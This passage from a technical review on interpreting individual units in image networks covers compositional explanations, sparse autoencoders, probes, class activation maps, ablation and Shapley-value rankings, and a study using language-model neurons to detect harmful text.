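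Formulas still require outlines of every concept. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, replaced the human outlines with those from CAT-Seg, a model that outlines whatever a user names. On a scene network, formulas for the strongest activations had an average IoU of 0.079 with the model's outlines and 0.070 with human ones. Each score uses a different set of outlines, so the difference does not mean that the model's labels are more correct. For these activations, the two sets of formulas shared 56% of their concepts. Some of the differences were trivial, such as "CD player" in one and "video player" in the other for the same unit.

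The method is more useful where nobody has outlined anything suitable. For a network trained on bird species, the alternative, outlines from ordinary scenes, gave labels such as "pool table". That label had an IoU of 0.328, far above the usual scores, but was useless for understanding how the network tells birds apart. One hundred people rated the formulas' relevance to the task from 1 to 5. Formulas based on bird terms and the model's outlines averaged 4.30, and those based on scenes averaged 1.51.

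A user can also add missing terms to the list. One unit in the scene network seemed to respond to shop windows, which the list did not include, so the search selected words related to brand names. When the researchers added the missing terms, the search selected them and the IoU rose. Adding terms only widens the choice of words, since the search would not have selected them if they had fitted badly.

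### Sparse autoencoders and trained probes

A sparse autoencoder learns combinations of units without any labels. Let *h* be the list of a layer's activations. The autoencoder computes a longer list of features *z* and uses it to rebuild *h*:

*z* = ReLU(*Wh* + *b*),  *ĥ* = *Dz*,

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. A common version of the training minimises

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ* Σⱼ *z*ⱼ.

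The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most features at zero for any one input. Each feature is a weighted combination of units with a threshold, much like a combination in *Net2Vec*, except that the training does not specify which concept it should represent.

These features can be more coherent than units. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained autoencoders on CLIP and found that images activating the same feature resemble each other more than images activating the same CLIP unit. But a feature could score very well on this measure of coherence and still miss nine lamps in ten. Someone who wants a lamp detector also has to search thousands of features for the right one.

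In 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic discussed using sparse autoencoder features to build better classifiers, for instance to detect requests for dangerous biological information, but cautioned that many of the hoped-for benefits had yet to appear. For language models, later comparisons have mostly favoured ordinary probes. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found that classifiers built on the features had no consistent advantage over simpler ones trained directly on the activations, even when labels were scarce or the classes unbalanced. A probe is trained on labels for the exact distinction that matters, whereas an autoencoder may split that distinction over several features or leave it out of the reconstruction. If Cammarata is right that the units are already clean, the autoencoder is also unnecessary for most purposes.

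A sparse probe is a classifier limited to *k* units, so it falls between a single unit and a full probe. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) trained sparse probes on language models and varied *k* to see how widely the models spread each feature. The same procedure is a practical way to decide how many units an image detector needs. If accuracy on new images barely rises after *k* = 1, one unit is enough.

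### Detecting harmful text without labels

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) compares chosen neurons with trained classifiers. Shone and Dunlap looked for neurons in open-weight language models that could detect harmful text "zero-shot", without any labelled examples. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, using three kinds of evidence: the passages that activate a neuron most, an automatically generated description of what activates it, and a readout of what it contributes to the model's output.

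The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. One would expect this ordering from *Net2Vec*, although *Net2Vec* used labels for both the single units and the combinations.

The comparison with keyword search matters because people often use keywords when they have no labels. A neuron can respond to a request for a weapon that never uses the word "weapon". But using neurons without labels still takes work, because someone has to run a large collection of text through the model and produce the descriptions. Without labels, nobody can tell whether the chosen neuron is a good detector. The result also concerns text, so the accuracy lost by using a single image unit needs to be measured separately.

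### Accuracy and labelling cost

The choice depends mostly on how many labelled examples are available and how costly errors are.

| Detector | Labels needed to build it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Unit found from a word or description | none | may detect something related instead |
| Best unit on labelled images | a small set | misses examples that other units would catch |
| About 16 weighted units | a larger set | may learn whatever accompanies the concept |
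| Probe on the whole layer | preferably 100 or more images of the concept | overfits when examples are few |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | none for training, some for choosing | may not match the concept wanted |

The detectors in every row need further labelled images for testing, so one that requires no training labels saves only part of the labelling work. For a rare concept, most of that work is finding examples. Finding 100 monarchs in the collection that Gale and colleagues used would require looking through about 58,000 random photographs, or about 7,000 that activate the butterfly unit fc6.1199 above the threshold discussed earlier.

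A mediocre unit can thus be used to collect examples for training a probe to replace it. Those examples should come from several activation levels, because a probe trained only on the top images would learn to recognize the monarchs that the unit already detects. The training set should also include a few hundred random photographs from below the threshold, and the test set should contain photographs chosen without using the unit.

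A single unit may be good enough as it is for sorting a photo collection or suggesting where to look. If missing an object would have serious consequences, it is worth comparing the best unit with a small combination, with both fitted on the same images and scored on new ones. If the combination's advantage is smaller than the spread between repeated fits, it does not justify the labelling that the extra units require.

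## Choosing units by how much the network relies on them

A unit can be a good lamp detector even if the network doesn't rely on it. The later layers may give its output almost no weight, or may get the same information from another unit. This matters to someone who wants to explain why the network labelled a photograph "living room", or to check that the label was based on acceptable evidence, but not to someone who only wants to find lamps.

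Singh and Krishna (2026), in *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, studied a vision transformer that fills in hidden parts of radar images, which contain a grainy noise called speckle. They found that the units that best detected speckle were not the ones that mattered for reducing its effect on the reconstructions. Thirty-six units responded selectively to speckle. When the researchers ran the network on noisy scenes but gave these units the activations they had on clean versions of the same scenes, the reconstructions got slightly worse. Doing the same with 64 other units in an early layer, chosen by their estimated effect on the result, recovered 44% of the quality lost to speckle. Almost all of this gain remained when they held the 36 speckle units at their noisy values.

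To choose units by their effect in a classifier, researchers usually start from an output class, such as "living room", rather than an object. They can estimate the units' effect on that class from the network's weights or measure it by removing units.

### Ranking units by the final layer's weights

The weights are easiest to use when a single layer of them connects the units to the class scores. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, rebuilt several networks this way. They replaced the fully connected layers with a new convolutional layer and a step that adds up the values on each unit's map. The score for class *c* is then

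*S*(*c*) = Σₖ *w*ₖ(*c*) Σ *f*ₖ(*x*, *y*),

where *f*ₖ(*x*, *y*) is the activation of unit *k* at one position, the second sum runs over all positions, and *w*ₖ(*c*) is the unit's weight for the class. Adding up the units at each position first gives the same total, so each position has its own share of the score:

*M*(*x*, *y*) = Σₖ *w*ₖ(*c*) *f*ₖ(*x*, *y*).

This grid is the class activation map. Enlarged to the size of the photograph, it shows which regions raised the score.

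The same weights rank the units for each class. In a network trained on scenes, the top units for "living room" detected sofas, tables and fireplaces, and those for "classroom" detected blackboards, chairs and tables. In a network trained on ImageNet, units for dog faces and body fur ranked highest for the Lakeland terrier.

The change makes the network somewhat less accurate. AlexNet's error on ImageNet rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, or to 44.9% with two extra convolutional layers.

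A large weight also does not guarantee a large effect, as this invented example for one living-room photograph shows.

| Unit | Weight for "living room" | Weight for "bedroom" | Sum of its map | Added to "living room" | Added to "bedroom" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireplace | 2.0 | 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Sofa | 0.5 | 0.1 | 40 | 20 | 4 |
| Wall | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60 | 24 | 24 |

The fireplace unit has the largest weight, but the wall unit adds the most to the living-room score because it is active over much of the image. The wall unit adds just as much to the bedroom score, so it doesn't help separate the two classes. The sofa unit separates them best, with a difference of 16.

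Further back in the network, no single weight connects a unit to a class. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) instead use gradients, which measure how much a small change in a unit's activation would change the class score. They combine a unit's gradients with its activation to calculate its contribution to the score. In ResNet-50, the contributions for an image were concentrated in fewer units than the activations were, and some highly active units lowered the score.

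The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder to find groups of units that contribute together. Removing 2% of a layer's units, chosen from the two groups most relevant to the class "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on that class and had little effect on others. When the groups were based on activations, the researchers had to remove more units to get the same effect.

### Ranking units by the accuracy lost without them

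Bau and colleagues measured the importance of units in the VGG-16 that contains the airplane unit. They forced only one unit in the last convolutional layer to output zero and recorded how much worse the network became at telling one scene class from all the others. They repeated this for all 512 units in the layer to rank them by importance for each class. The four most important units for "ski resort" detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

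They then removed whole sets of units, using training images for the ranking and held-out images for the test.

| Units left in the layer | Ski resort against other scenes | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the top 4 | 64.0% | – |
| All but the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| Guessing | 50% | 0.27% |

The ski-resort column gives balanced accuracy, which makes the losses look smaller than they are. The network's informedness (recall minus the false-alarm rate) falls from 0.63 to 0.28 without the top four units and to 0.07 without the top 20.

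Accuracy over all classes barely changes because ski resorts are only one class in 365. Misclassifying every ski resort would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.27 points. It fell by 0.7 points, so other classes must have lost accuracy too, perhaps other snowy or mountainous scenes.

Ski resorts are typical. Averaged over the 365 classes, keeping only the 20 most important units for a class lowered its balanced accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing those 20 lowered it to 53.0%.

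Importance is also linked to how well a unit matches a concept. Units that ranked among the four most important for many classes had higher IoUs than units that were important to one class or none. The network is therefore more likely to use a unit with a clear label. Part of the link may come from the images, though. Trees, for instance, appear in many kinds of scene and cover enough pixels to allow a high IoU.

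Attacks on the network that were computed without the ranking gave further evidence for it. Bau and colleagues altered 1,000 images imperceptibly so that the network misclassified them. The units whose activations changed most were generally those ranked as important to the original class or the false one. For example, an attack that made the network classify a ski resort as a bedroom lowered the activations of units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and raised those of units for beds, heads and sofas.

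### Why selective units can look unimportant

Two years earlier, a similar experiment had led Morcos and colleagues to conclude that studying highly selective units may be misleading. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, they compared each unit's class selectivity index with the drop in the network's overall performance when they set the unit to zero. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation was only 0.095. In one trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.43, so removing selective units tended to do less damage than removing others. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later ones showed no relationship. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, selective units were no more important than the rest.

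Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that overall accuracy is the wrong measure of how much a network relies on a unit. For example, removing a bed unit from conv5 of an AlexNet trained on scenes lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points. For more than half of the conv5 units, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

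Both findings can be true because a large loss in a few classes barely changes average accuracy. Suppose removing unit A lowers accuracy on one class by 50 points and leaves the other 364 unchanged, while removing unit B lowers accuracy on every class by half a point. Overall accuracy falls by 0.14 points without A and by 0.5 points without B. By that measure B is more than three times as important, although no class depends on it much. Zhou and colleagues found roughly this pattern in their network. The more selective a unit was, the less its removal hurt overall accuracy and the more it hurt accuracy on the worst-affected class.

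When a unit is removed, the largest accuracy loss among the 365 classes is partly due to chance. With 200 test images per class, suppose that removing a unit changed the network's answers at random, from right to wrong on 3% of each class's images and from wrong to right on another 3%. The worst class would typically still lose about 5 points. Chance can't explain a loss of 23 or 50 points, but it may account for much of a smaller one. Removing random mixtures of units is a useful comparison because chance affects those results too. Zhou and colleagues found that removing a random mixture hurt the worst-affected class less than removing a single unit did.

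A unit's matches with visual concepts also help to predict which class will lose the most accuracy. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the IoU scores of units from three copies of AlexNet and tested it on two other copies. It correctly identified this class for 38.7% of units, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing among 365 classes.

Differences in training may have contributed to the disagreement. Zhou and colleagues found that batch normalisation makes single classes depend less on single units, and Morcos and colleagues used it in their convolutional networks. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, had a stronger effect. Applying it to whole conv5 maps greatly reduced both the largest accuracy loss for any class and the number of units that matched a concept.

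### Changing selectivity during training

Removing units from a finished network cannot show whether it needed selective units in the first place, because the later layers learned to work with the units that were there. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed selectivity during training. They minimised

loss = classification loss − *α* × average selectivity,

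so a negative *α* discourages selective units and a positive one encourages them.

In a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, discouraging selectivity with *α* = −1 lowered its average from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. At *α* = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy returned to about its original level. Encouraging selectivity reduced accuracy at every strength tested, down to about 25% at *α* = 5. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity to about a twentieth of its usual level lowered accuracy by only about 2%.

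A network might reduce the penalty on selectivity by spreading selectivity over several units, and a weighted combination of those units could still recover it. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by computing how selective the best combination in each layer could be. Overall, this upper limit fell along with the selectivity of single units, but it hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers, where people usually look for object detectors. In those layers, the information may therefore have moved from single units to combinations instead of disappearing.

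The index also measures selectivity for output classes, not for objects, so an excellent wheel detector can have a low score. The experiments show that networks can classify well with much less class selectivity than they normally learn. They don't show that networks can classify well without units that detect wheels or snow, or that an ordinary network doesn't rely on its selective units.

### What to put in a unit's place

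Setting a unit to zero removes its information, but it also gives the later layers a value that they may use as evidence. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of language models, points out that zero is an arbitrary choice with no special reason to be considered neutral. The problem also affects image networks. Hesse and colleagues tested which final-layer units certain image patches suppress, and found a significant effect in all 512 units of VGG-19 and 2,036 of the 2,048 in ResNet-50. The later layers may use a zero from such a unit as evidence that something is present.

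A common alternative is to use the unit's average activation, or its activation on another image. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all these choices on one scale. If *a* is the unit's activation on the input, *a*′ its activation on a contrasting input, and *v* the replacement, then

*λ* = (2*v* − *a* − *a*′) / (*a* − *a*′).

Leaving the unit alone gives *λ* = 1, replacing its activation with its activation on the contrasting input gives −1, and using the midpoint of the two gives 0. The tests used language models, but the formula works for any unit. Suppose a snow unit has an activation of 8 on a ski resort (the original input), 2 on a beach (the contrasting input) and 3 on average. Replacing the 8 with the average gives *λ* = −0.67, and replacing it with zero gives −1.67. Setting the unit to zero therefore removes the evidence of snow and also makes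 the ski resort look less snowy than the beach.

In their CIFAR-10 networks, Morcos and colleagues found that replacing a unit's activation with its average did significantly more damage than setting it to zero.

Some of the damage may also come from disturbing the network at a sensitive place, regardless of what the removed part was doing. Kousar and Zia (2026) devised a control for this in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*. They replaced a block's output with its average, which changes each channel by some amount, and then shuffled those changes among the channels. The shuffled disturbance had the same size and location but no longer matched what the block had computed.

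In MambaVision, a recent type of image network, the real and shuffled changes reduced accuracy by almost the same amount. In DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, the real change reduced it by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled one, so the control can detect blocks whose content matters. These experiments removed whole blocks, but to test a single unit, one could make a change of the same size in other units of the layer and compare the losses.

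A simpler control is to remove random units. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) ranked the channels of an image classifier by how strongly each was tied to the tail of one Birman cat. Removing 70% of the channels, starting with those most closely tied to the tail, reduced the probability of the correct class to 0.61. The probability was 0.83 after random removal and 0.88 when the least closely tied channels were removed first. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) used a stricter version, which drew random controls from the same layers as the suspected parts and repeated the draw ten times.

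### Units that stand in for each other

Suppose a network has two identical units that detect lamps, and the next layer uses whichever has the higher value. Removing either one alone changes nothing, but removing both leaves the network unable to detect lamps. A ranking based on single removals would put both units last. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) makes the general point that, because of redundancy, a component is not shown to be unimportant just because removing it has no effect.

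In real networks, removing parts together can do much more damage than their separate removals would suggest. When Kousar and Zia removed all blocks of one type from MambaVision, the damage was 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the losses from removing each block alone. Shuffled changes of the same size compounded much less, so most of the extra damage came from losing what the blocks had computed.

The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, accounts for such interactions by averaging the loss from removing a unit over every order in which all the units could be removed. Removing the first lamp unit causes no loss in the half of the orders where it goes before its twin, and the full loss in the half where it goes second, so each twin gets a value of one half. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) makes the same calculation for two identical models and notes that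 the value of one half does not show that either one is dispensable as long as the other remains.

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, estimated Shapley values for 200 hidden units in a small digit classifier. Removing the 40 units with the highest values reduced accuracy to chance if training had penalised large weights, but only to 50% if it had not, because classification depended on more units in the unpenalised networks. In unpenalised networks with up to 50 hidden units, the size of a unit's weights had almost no correlation with its Shapley value, which is another reason to check a ranking by weight against the effect of removing units.

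When a unit is removed from a network, other parts sometimes seem to compensate for it. Ahmad and colleagues argue that in language models this is often an illusion. Suppose a snow unit raises the ski-resort score by 10 but also activates a later unit that lowers it by 3. Removing the snow unit lowers the score by only 7, which looks like compensation, but the later unit has only stopped subtracting its 3. Of the 81 components they tested in four language models, 52 behaved like this later unit. If image networks contain similar units, removing a unit will understate how much its own signal contributes to the score.

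The ski-resort experiment holds up fairly well against these objections. If the other 492 units had contained a good substitute for the top 20, the network could still have recognised ski resorts without them. Accuracy on all classes stayed at 52.6%, so setting the 20 units to zero did not disrupt the network in general. The zeros may still have acted as evidence against ski resorts. Repeating the test with activations from other scenes in place of the zeros would show how much of the loss came from that.
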